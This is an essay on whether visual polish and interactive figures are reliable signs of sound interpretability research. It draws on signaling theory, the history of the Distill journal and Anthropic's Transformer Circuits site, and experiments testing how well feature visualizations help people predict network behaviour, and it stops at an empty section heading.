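# Design polish and interactive presentation as credibility signals in interpretability research

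## How presentation can act as evidence about research

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the network's internal parts. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write what the network learns, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the resulting numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing whether the description is right.

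Much of the best-known interpretability research was published as interactive articles, which are web pages with figures that readers can manipulate. Distill, an online machine-learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, specialized in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits early studies published in Distill with laying the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for step-by-step mechanisms inside a network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its interpretability research in a similar style on its Transformer Circuits site.

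Polish is the quality of a publication's presentation, including its typography, layout, custom figures, interactivity and edited prose. Evidential quality is how strongly a publication's data and tests support its claims. A beautiful article can rely on six hand-picked examples, and a careful experiment can appear in a drab PDF.

### Why readers go by what they can see

Readers who cannot fully check a piece of work look for credibility signals, visible traits that help them decide whether to trust it. Readers of interpretability research have many reasons to rely on these signals, including the lack of agreed tests. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers score one kind of tool by how accurately it rebuilds a model's internal activity and another by how far it shifts the model's behavior, even when people use both for the same job. Benchmarks such as MIB for circuits and SAEBench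 for sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set) help readers compare methods, but they seldom settle whether a particular explanation of a particular model is true. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards.

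Wrong explanations can look fine. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, meaning that an explanation seems logical and coherent to its audience, from faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the model does. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which people examined the text that most strongly activated a direction in the internal activity of BERT, a Google language model, and gave that direction very different meanings depending on which data set the text came from. Any one of those sets of examples might have convinced a reader if printed alone. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking (showing only the examples that fit a claim) and missing baselines among the field's standing problems, and they warn that current habits reward explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful".

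In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic keeps private, so outsiders can read the account but cannot rerun the analysis on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues also treat qualitative investigations as the best judge of a method, so much depends on how readers receive the written cases. Anthropic has since released a library for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one model output and how they influenced each other. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The library works on popular models with public weights, so outsiders can now test the method, though not the findings about Haiku.

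Checking a paper's results, where possible, has usually been slow. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 162. Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, had start and finish dates for 90 of those successes, which took a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8. These are calendar days that include time spent on other work, and they come from one person reimplementing papers published before 2018. Few readers will spend seven weeks on an article to decide whether to believe it. Interpretability research adds further work. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits its method finds took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

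AI agents are starting to make this checking easier. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that examines an interpretability project's code and data alongside the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Until such checks become routine, most readers will judge the research by the article.

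### What polish does for a reader

Some polish makes an argument clearer. A diagram of which component feeds which, or a paragraph edited until its claim fits in one sentence, lets readers see what the author is asserting. This makes mistakes easier to find, though it does not make the claim more likely to be true.

Polish can also give readers access to data. Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, features a handwriting model that lets readers enter their own examples and watch the network's activity change. This helps guard against cherry-picking because readers choose the examples. But the access extends only to the data the author has loaded, so readers given a polished menu of twelve cases still see only what the author selected.

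Fine typography, a custom palette and smooth animation make a paper look impressive and show that someone put effort into the page, but they have no bearing on whether the experiment had a control. Unlike clarity and access, an impressive look does not by itself help a reader judge the evidence.

A single figure may clarify a result, give readers access to the data, and look polished, so these functions are easy to confuse. A rough way to separate them is to imagine the same content in a plain document with a link to the data. If readers would understand less, the figure was adding clarity; if they would be less able to check the result, it was adding access; and any other difference is a matter of appearance.

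A plain statement can sometimes be a better guide to the strength of evidence than a site's design. The Transformer Circuits site, for example, carries informal notes as well as major papers, and in *Circuits Updates* (2025) Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Costly signals, halos and institutions

Polished presentation can still be evidence of good research if good researchers find it easier to produce. A costly signal is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out this logic for job applicants. Before hiring, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity.

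In a simple example, an employer hires from two groups of applicants, whose members are worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants will not get that much education if 2 − *y*\* is below 1, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. More productive applicants will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is above 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing.

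Employers can use education to tell the two groups apart only if it costs one group more than the other. Spence shows that even when the cost is the same, everyone may keep getting the education, because anyone who stops gets the lower wage. A requirement can therefore last for years while employers learn nothing from it.

If readers take the place of Spence's employers and polish takes the place of education, the condition is fairly demanding. Polish has to be easier to produce for people whose research is sound, not just for people with money. Spence's employers also discover after hiring how productive each person is, and adjust their beliefs. Readers of interpretability research may get that correction late or never, so a mistaken belief about what polish indicates could last a long time.

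The halo effect is the tendency to let one good trait, such as beauty, raise one's judgment of unrelated traits. A reader under its influence doesn't reason that careful people make careful figures; the science just seems better because the page is pleasant. Both the halo effect and that reasoning increase trust in polished work, so they are hard to distinguish from outside. Their effects should differ once polish becomes easy to produce. Readers who took polish as a sign of effort would then have a reason to stop trusting it, but the halo effect could persist because it never depended on that inference. Researchers have run several experiments on whether attractive graphics raise trust.

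Polished papers also tend to come from well-known institutions, so readers can easily attribute to one what belongs to the other. Spence calls traits a person can alter "signals" and those they can't "indices". An author's institution is close to an index, since researchers don't change employers for a single paper. Polish seems more like a signal, since anyone can in principle redraw a figure, but it takes designers, engineers, time and tools. Distill (2021) reported that its volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, and named the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill required as the main bottleneck. Spence notes that when altering a trait isn't worth it, people leave it alone and it becomes an index in practice, and gives home ownership among loan applicants as an example. Polish may well be such an index for a researcher working alone.

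### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field produces 100 papers, 40 from rich labs and 60 from independent researchers. Of the rich labs' papers, 75% are sound and 90% are polished. Of the independents' papers, 50% are sound and 10% are polished. Within each group, polish is unrelated to soundness, so the rich labs polish 27 of their 30 sound papers and 9 of their 10 unsound ones.

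| | Polished, sound | Polished, unsound | Unpolished, sound | Unpolished, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich labs (40) | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Independents (60) | 3 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| All papers (100) | 30 | 12 | 30 | 28 |

Of the 42 polished papers, 30 (71%) are sound, compared with 30 of the 58 unpolished papers (52%). Preferring polished papers is therefore a sensible policy for a reader who sees only the pages.

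Once the reader knows whether a rich lab or an independent researcher wrote each paper, polish gives no further evidence that the paper is sound, because it was only a proxy for the institution. Among the rich labs' papers, 27 of the 36 polished ones and 3 of the 4 unpolished ones are sound, which is 75% in both cases. Among the independents' papers, 3 of the 6 polished ones and 27 of the 54 unpolished ones are sound, which is 50% in both cases.

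Reading only polished work also hurts independent researchers. Independents and rich labs each produced 30 sound papers, but someone who follows this policy will find 27 of the rich labs' papers and only 3 of the independents'.

Now suppose that better tools let the independents polish 90% of their papers too. There are then 90 polished papers, 36 from rich labs and 54 from independents, and 27 from each group are sound. So 54 of the 90 polished papers are sound, or 60%, the same share as in the whole field. Of the 10 unpolished papers, 6 are sound, which is also 60%. Polish no longer helps readers tell which papers are sound, even though no one's research has become worse.

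Something similar has already happened with prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew on 2.1 million preprints from before July 2024. For those posted since 2023, they compared the complexity of the writing with whether a peer-reviewed venue later published the paper. More complex prose was associated with higher odds of publication among manuscripts without signs of AI assistance, but with lower odds among AI-assisted ones. This reversal is a stronger result than in the invented example, where the signal only stops being informative. However, complex prose is only a small part of polish, and publication is an imprecise measure of soundness.

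Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who lose this cue will rely on pedigree and institution instead. A reader in the example would do the same, because once polish is useless, the group label is the best remaining guide (75% against 50%). That reader would then trust all 30 sound papers by independents less.

### If clear figures require understanding

Polish could plausibly be related to soundness within each group, although the example assumed it isn't. To draw how a mechanism works, an author has to decide what connects to what, and one who doesn't understand the mechanism clearly may get stuck. If so, good figures take less effort for people who understand their own results, which is Spence's condition, and polish remains evidence of soundness even when the reader knows where the author works.

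Polish would be informative within each group if the totals stayed the same but sound papers were more likely to be polished. For example, 29 of the rich labs' 36 polished papers might be sound (81%), but only 1 of their 4 unpolished ones (25%). For the independents, 5 of 6 polished papers might be sound (83%), compared with 25 of 54 unpolished ones (46%). A reader who ignored polish would then lose information. Yet 25 of the independents' 30 sound papers would still be unpolished, so even an informative signal does little for researchers who cannot afford polish.

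Raff's data give this view some support, mainly on clarity. Of the 26 traits in the 2019 study, readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction, while the numbers of plots, conceptual diagrams and other figures had no significant relationship with it. In the 2020 analysis, Raff estimated that reproduction time was reduced by a factor of 4.46 for the most readable papers, while the least readable took 3.7 times longer. But the readability score was the number of readings Raff needed before the algorithm was fully implemented, so a paper could have been rated hard to read because its method was flawed and impossible to follow. The number of figures is also a poor measure of their quality, and a reproducible paper may still draw the wrong conclusion.

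Presentation is weakest as evidence about research when a designer or an AI tool can make the figures without the author understanding much. It is strongest when the figures let readers explore the data by choosing their own examples. Allowing this is risky for an author unless the results are solid, because a reader could find the failures in an afternoon, and cheaper design tools do not remove that risk.

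## Distill, the journal that reviewed design alongside scientific integrity

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at the research group Google Brain, launched Distill in March 2017 because they thought explanatory and visual work got too little credit. In a post on Google's research blog, also titled *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that many significant contributions (explanations, interactive articles and visualizations) did not count as "real academic contributions" because no venue would publish them. Olah (2017) wrote that explaining other people's discoveries often felt "illegitimate" next to making new ones, even though Olah's illustrated blog articles on deep learning had more than two million reads.

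The founders' remedy was to publish such work in something that universities would recognize as a journal. Distill had peer review, a serial number, a Google Scholar listing and authors' affiliations at the top of each article. It turned away articles that had already appeared elsewhere in much the same form, partly so that nobody would mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a real paper. In 2017, then, the founders hoped that a journal's standing would give the format credibility, and did not expect good design to make research look rigorous to academics.

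### Explanations as interfaces to ideas

The editors published their fuller argument, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), two days after the launch. Research debt builds up when researchers publish discoveries without digesting them well enough for others to use. If an author spends effort *a* on explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* on understanding it, the total is *a* + *bN*, and increasing *a* can reduce *b* for every reader. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in total. An author who spends another 100 hours on such an article makes up for that time by saving each reader 3.6 seconds. With only 100 readers, the saving would have to be an hour each. This is a good reason to polish an article that many people will read, and it applies whether or not the article's conclusions are right.

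Olah and Carter argued that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much understanding as the original discovery, and that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. In a 2018 editorial, Distill's editors rejected the view of explanations as "a layer of polish on top of ideas" and called the best ones "interfaces to ideas", meaning ways of thinking about a concept and working with it. If the editors were right, a good explanation would be a hard-to-fake signal of understanding. But a good interface can still have a false idea behind it. An armillary sphere, for example, helps people work out where the stars will be, although it puts the Earth at the center.

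The editors' main example was *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017), an article about a common method for training neural networks. The basic method, gradient descent, adjusts a network's numbers in small steps that reduce its error. Momentum adds a fraction *β* of the previous step to each new one. Goh compared the two methods on a bowl-shaped function, where the error splits into independent components, one for each direction of curvature. With a step size of *α*, gradient descent multiplies a component with curvature *λ* by 1 − *αλ* at every step. Components with very small *λ* hardly shrink, so progress slows after a fast start.

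Goh turned this picture into interactive figures. According to Distill, the work exposed gaps in Goh's own thinking, in particular that momentum flattened the differences between the components in surprising ways. The editors probably meant Goh's result, derived in a footnote, that over a wide range of settings the rate at which a component shrinks depends only on *β*. For example, if *αλ* is 0.02 for one component and 0.5 for another, gradient descent multiplies them by 0.98 and 0.5 at each step. With momentum at *β* = 0.81, both shrink in the long run by a factor of about 0.9 per step, so the slow component speeds up and the fast one slows down.

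This is one case, and it comes from editors who had worked on the article, but it suggests that building a figure can improve the thinking behind it. Readers still can't necessarily judge an author's understanding from how a figure looks. Goh's insight came from making the figures work, but much of their finish came from Carter, whom Goh thanks in the acknowledgments for completely redesigning many of the interactive widgets and giving the figures a coherent look.

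Good figures also did not guarantee correct mathematics. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript, and a reader caught an off-by-one error in an equation. The footnote on convergence gives the rate as 2√*β*, but the formulas just above it lead to √*β*. At *β* = 0.81, the printed rate would be 1.8, so the error would grow.

### What reviewers scored

External reviewers received a worksheet from Distill with eleven items to score from 1 to 5, in three groups.

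| Part of the worksheet | What reviewers scored |
|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | Significance of the contributions |
| Outstanding communication | Structure; writing style; diagram and interface style; impact of the diagrams, interfaces or other tools for thought; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
| Scientific correctness and integrity | Support for the claims; evaluation of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene |

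A reviewer could therefore give an article 5 for its diagrams and 2 for the support behind its claims. Separate scores make it harder to mistake good diagrams for good evidence. The editors also wrote at the top of the worksheet that even the best communicated content is "only as valuable as the underlying content". But the same person filled in both groups of scores, with the communication items first, so the halo effect could still have led a reviewer who liked the figures to score the evidence generously.

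Interactive diagrams could also earn credit twice. Reviewers scored their style and impact under communication, but the item on replication also lists them, along with notebooks and open-source code, as things that make results easier to replicate or falsify. Credit for replication is fair when a diagram lets readers try new inputs, but not when it only animates a result the author chose.

Distill accepted only articles that communicated well, and it acknowledged that its standards meant rejecting good articles that other venues might publish, so a sound but plain paper had little chance. Because nearly everything in the journal was polished, polish was of little use for choosing between two Distill articles. But readers could tell from the distinctive look that an article had come through Distill, where reviewers had also examined its claims. The journal made the reviews of published articles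 public on GitHub. Readers who learned from Distill to associate this style with careful research were relying partly on that review, and the association would become unreliable once other people used the style without it.

### The hours behind an article

Distill warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a post about publishing in the journal, Greydanus (2020) advised allowing about twice as long as for a conference paper, and twice as long again for the review. Olah already spent 50 to 200 hours on most blog articles before Distill existed.

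The editors knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for this kind of article, so they offered to help. By August 2018, according to Distill, that help could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and volunteers with full-time research jobs provided all of it. At 80 hours each, the 12 papers published by then would have taken 960 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

Mentoring also put the editors in an awkward position, because they coached authors and then had to decide whether to accept the result. In 2018 they dropped the mentoring policy and began to consider only complete articles, judged as submitted. This reduced the conflict between the two roles but was harder on authors without a designer. Some of the help continued anyway, and when Distill announced its hiatus in 2021, it said this help sometimes amounted to co-authorship. An article's polish could therefore reflect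 many hours of work by people not listed as authors.

By August 2018, Distill had counted more than a million unique readers, and its papers averaged about 23 citations each. That citation average would have placed it in the top 2% of journals in a standard citation index, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones. The average also doesn't show how much presentation contributed, as opposed to the choice of topics or the authors' reputations.

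### How many readers checked anything

In a launch post in *Distill*, Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, argued that "readers" was no longer the right word for people who could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. Several articles soon came close to this ideal. They included notebooks, documents that run code in the browser, next to some of their diagrams so that readers could reproduce the diagrams and then alter them. The editors called this "active reproducibility" because it made repeating the work convenient, not just possible.

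By August 2018, over 6,000 people had opened a notebook. Distill put this at around 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebook links, which implies about 200,000 viewers. Fewer people must have used a notebook to check a result, since some will have opened one out of curiosity and closed it again. The figure also leaves out people who used only the interactive diagrams in the articles, which took less effort and probably attracted many more people.

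It is a poor result if the aim was to turn readers into users, but it looks better next to ordinary peer review. Two reviewers read Goh's manuscript, whereas 6,000 more people could find errors in the article. If one of them finds a mistake, everyone can benefit, provided the others hear about it. Distill made it fairly easy to spread the word, because readers could raise problems publicly on GitHub. Under the journal's review policy, a serious problem that the author left unaddressed could also appear in the article's margin.

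The other 97% or so saw a link to a notebook and did not click it. For them the notebook was at most a credibility signal. It was a reasonable signal, since authors take a risk when they share working code, but these readers were relying on other people to have checked the notebook and reported any problems.

Even a reader who ran a notebook was running the author's code, usually on the model the author had chosen. Running it can confirm that the code produces the figure and show what happens with other inputs. It helps much less in judging whether the author has interpreted the figure correctly, which is where explanations of neural networks often go wrong.

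### Google, the editors and the bylines

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive and former president of the Society for Scholarly Publishing, challenged Distill's independence in a June 2018 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Anderson counted ten articles in the journal. Of their 26 authors, 21 worked at Google, and 12 had been editors of the journal. Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization", but Anderson could find no record of it as a separate entity, and Google owned its web domain. The editors did not answer Anderson's emails. Anderson was tempted to dismiss Distill as "a corporate vanity journal", but found its public reviews on GitHub intriguing.

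Anderson's count of 12 editors is a count of bylines, not people. It adds six articles co-authored by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after the article had appeared. These three editors accounted for 12 of 26 author credits, and Olah and Carter alone accounted for 11.

The Google figure matters at least as much to readers. Google employees received 21 of the 26 credits, so a reader who trusted Distill articles for their polish was mostly trusting articles from one of the world's richest research organizations. Ten articles are far too few to tell whether the polish added any information beyond the Google affiliation.

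Two months after Anderson's post, Distill acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community and changed its procedure for finding independent acting editors. Editors could not take part in reviewing their own papers, and an acting editor at arm's length from the authors handled these cases. Distill defended itself more fully in its 2021 hiatus note, arguing that few people were interested in making this kind of article, so it was natural for the editors to write a good share of them. It had also invited some authors to become editors only after publishing their work. The editors considered their own articles a public good but thought the structure of a journal made them look corrupt. They had held back several that they thought readers would value.

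This plausibly explains how so few people wrote so much, and the arm's-length rule addresses the simplest charge, that editors accepted their own papers. But it doesn't solve the problem that the editors set the standard for design and were unusually good at meeting it. The note also contains little about Google, though that charge was somewhat weaker by then because several of the central figures had left the company. The journal depended more on a small circle of people than on any one employer.

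### One reader's trust and the institutions' indifference

Greydanus had admired Distill from its early days, and explained in 2020 that the tidy figures, demos and readable writing were signs that the authors "knew a lot about their craft". Greydanus, a trained researcher, was openly inferring competence from polish. "Craft" might mean machine learning or explaining it, and polish is much better evidence of skill at explaining. When Greydanus later wrote such an article, Olah and other editors spent a lot of time teaching the necessary skills, and the draft was restarted from scratch a couple of times. A reader who admired the finished diagrams would therefore have been judging the editors' work as well as the author's.

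Greydanus also helped draft the hiatus note, in which the editors gave up on the theory behind the journal. They no longer believed that publishing in Distill much affected how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. Their impression was that open-minded institutions would take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by publication in Distill. They gave no data on hiring or promotion.

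The two judgments are compatible. Greydanus was judging some authors as a reader, while the editors were writing about whether institutions count an explanation as research. A hiring committee can think highly of the person who made an interactive article and still not count it as a publication. The editors' conclusion was also about the venue. They wrote that open-minded institutions respected "high-quality articles", and after four years of reviewing diagrams, they presumably considered an article's appearance part of its quality. Readers may well have trusted authors more because of their articles' polish, even though publishing in the journal did not bring those authors academic credit.

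Without that credit to offer, the journal had less reason to exist. Its volunteers were burning out, and its editors concluded that most authors would be better off self-publishing. Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, at first for a year and then indefinitely.

### From Distill to Transformer Circuits

Distill, which had published influential work on feature visualization, tried a looser publishing format for its last large interpretability project, the Circuits thread. In 2018 the editors had worried that their standards might discourage authors from sharing early results. In March 2020 they opened the thread, a growing collection of short articles about how neurons connect in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with roughly 10,000 neurons. Experts in neighboring fields contributed critical comments, and Distill told readers to treat the contents as early exploratory research. Authors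 already in the thread decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor decided only if they disagreed.

The opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), was written by six OpenAI researchers, including Olah, Cammarata, Carter and Goh. It presented three claims as speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

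Some of the evidence was substantial. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. In one, they rotated images that activated a curve neuron. The neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation started, which might not have happened if the interpretation had been wrong. In another, they set a circuit's weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and the result behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that the neurons occasionally responded to something else. The article presents these tests and its broadest speculation in the same elegant style, so readers have to judge from the wording how firmly the authors believe each claim.

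The first articles on the Transformer Circuits site date from December 2021, five months after the hiatus began. On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team wrote that they believed interpretability research benefits greatly from interactive articles. They would previously have submitted theirs to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus they decided to make their own website. They took the Distill thread as their inspiration and listed it at the bottom of the page as the original. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) lists Anthropic as every author's affiliation. Carter and Olah are both among its authors, so by then both founding editors of Distill were publishing on the site. The site was still publishing in July 2026, when RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of its posts, carried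 a new paper.

Distill's people and format moved to the new site, but its review process did not. Articles there do not need an outside editor's approval, and they are published without the public reviews that accompanied Distill papers. The former editors may not have considered this much of a loss, since in the hiatus note they had questioned how well peer review catches errors and suggested that colleagues often give better feedback informally. Some articles on the new site also include comments and replications by outside researchers, a practice adapted from Distill, and a successful replication is better evidence than a favorable review. But the authors invite at least some of these contributions, and not every article has them.

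The new arrangement is more transparent about who is behind the work. Anderson complained that Distill's connection to Google was unclear, but did not object to a company journal that carried the company's name, as IBM's did. Anthropic puts its name on its research and does not claim to be a neutral venue. However, a style that readers may have learned to trust in a peer-reviewed journal now appears on a site run by the authors' employer.

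## Feature visualizations and the experiments that tested them

A feature visualization is an image that a computer generates to strongly activate a chosen part of a vision network. These images are among the most recognizable things Distill published, and researchers have since tested how much people learn from them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made them for InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which the Circuits thread later studied. Their images include patches of dog fur, several kinds of ball, and a mixture of cats, foxes and cars.

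### How to make a feature visualization

For each image, a unit in a vision network produces a number called its activation. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same detector at every position in the image. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* show channels.

The computer starts from random noise. It calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, each step replaces *x* with *x* + *η*∇*a*(*x*), where ∇*a*(*x*) lists the effect of changing each pixel and *η* sets the size of the step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a refined version of this rule and took 2,560 steps per image.

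On its own, this procedure mostly produces noise and fine repetitive patterns. The unit responds strongly to them, but a person sees nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints that favor natural-looking images. They can subtract a penalty, so that the computer maximizes *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) might add up the differences between neighboring pixels and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. The penalty removes noise but also discourages real edges. Researchers can also shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if the unit still responds to it after small changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

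They also had the computer adjust waves of color across the whole image instead of separate pixels. They thought the results looked much better, and the images developed faster, but they could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led to different images.

### What the constraints add to the picture

The constraints make the images more attractive and also affect what a reader concludes. A reader who sees fur will probably conclude that the unit detects fur, but a picture made with other constraints might have suggested something else. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a tradeoff. Weak constraints can produce images unlike the network's inputs in real use, while strong constraints make the images more realistic but may add things that usually accompany the feature without activating the unit. The most photorealistic images come from adding a second model trained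 on real pictures, but then it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Researchers also choose among finished images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses, with several runs that start from different noise. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation was not the one that looked most like a face, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a picture may then look clear partly because someone picked the clearest one.

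### What the 2017 article claimed

A computer could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that generated images have the advantage of separating the causes of the activation from things that merely accompany them. Photographs of dogs, for example, usually show eyes and faces together, so they may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. An image built up from noise should contain mainly what raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post announcing the article, the team wrote that it could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects.

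The article itself was more careful. One image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responded mostly to fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur, broadly confirmed this. The article called feature visualization one of the most promising research directions in interpretability, but warned: "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding."

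Readers could also look beyond the chosen examples, because an appendix showed every channel in the network. Three anonymous reviewers assessed the article, and Distill's criteria covered evidence as well as diagrams. But the article did not report any test of whether people could use the images to predict what the network would do. Three years later, researchers ran that test using the article's public code and exact settings.

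### Photographs beat the synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to predict which was the strong one. Participants usually also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or other photographs, and in a third condition there were no reference images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

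Ten people familiar with this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). The synthetic images helped a lot, since participants did little better than chance without reference images, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. On the trials they got right, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

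The second experiment had 23 participants and varied how many reference images they saw.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (first experiment) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (second experiment) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongly activating | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

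The last row most closely matches interpretability articles, which often show readers one picture per unit. With a single synthetic image, people chose correctly about two times in three, even though the photographs came from opposite extremes, which made the task as easy as possible. One striking picture of a unit probably teaches a reader less about the unit than it seems to.

Borowski and colleagues also checked for cherry-picking. Their first experiment included nine channels hand-picked because their images were easy to interpret, mostly from the 2017 article's selection, and 36 random ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels. The difference was not significant for synthetic images or photographs separately, but it was when the two were analyzed together (p = 0.035). Cherry-picking may have a small effect, but the images people choose to show do not seem to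 give a badly distorted impression of the rest.

The second experiment found no significant difference between ten people who knew this kind of network and thirteen who did not. Both groups did better with photographs than with the synthetic images. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for experts, but it gave no sign that the synthetic images contain information only experts can use.

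Participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that activated the same channel, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average was close to neutral, even though participants could use the images fairly well and all three channels they rated came from the hand-picked set. Their impressions varied widely. Some found certain images intuitive, others said that some images matched no concept they could understand, and a few found the images exhausting.

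### Was the comparison fair?

Reference photographs had an obvious advantage over synthetic images because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network handles natural images. They also noted that supporters of feature visualization had considered it a strength that the method did not depend on natural images. This is a good answer if the question is which images are more useful, but it leaves open whether the synthetic images contain information that this task did not measure.

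The synthetic images may also have done worse because they typically activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. The recognizable synthetic images therefore show how a channel responds under conditions that rarely or never occur in ordinary use.

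Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task itself. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they ran a later version of it on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other. They could sometimes rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references.

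Some of the 82% may therefore come from elimination rather than from understanding what the channel responds to. But elimination of this kind probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs, because photographs also did better when participants saw only strongly activating images.

### Do the images reveal causes?

The main claim for synthetic images is that they separate causes from correlations. Borowski and colleagues had not tested this directly, but Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to do so in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated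 the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should expect a patch over the eyes to lower the activation more than one over the ears.

The study used 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Each crowdworker saw one type of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed sets, or photographs blurred except for the key area | 66–67% |
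| None | 60 ± 3% |

People did better than chance without any reference images, probably because they could guess that the network responds to the main object. A simple rule of keeping the main object visible scored about 63%. The synthetic images improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no references, and by four over that rule. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

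Synthetic images did as well as photographs this time, but that is still a disappointing result because this task should have given the synthetic images an advantage. The patches all had the same size and shape, so some may have covered much more than the important detail. That would have made the task harder with every type of reference image, and perhaps hidden a small advantage for the synthetic ones.

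### Making the pictures show something else

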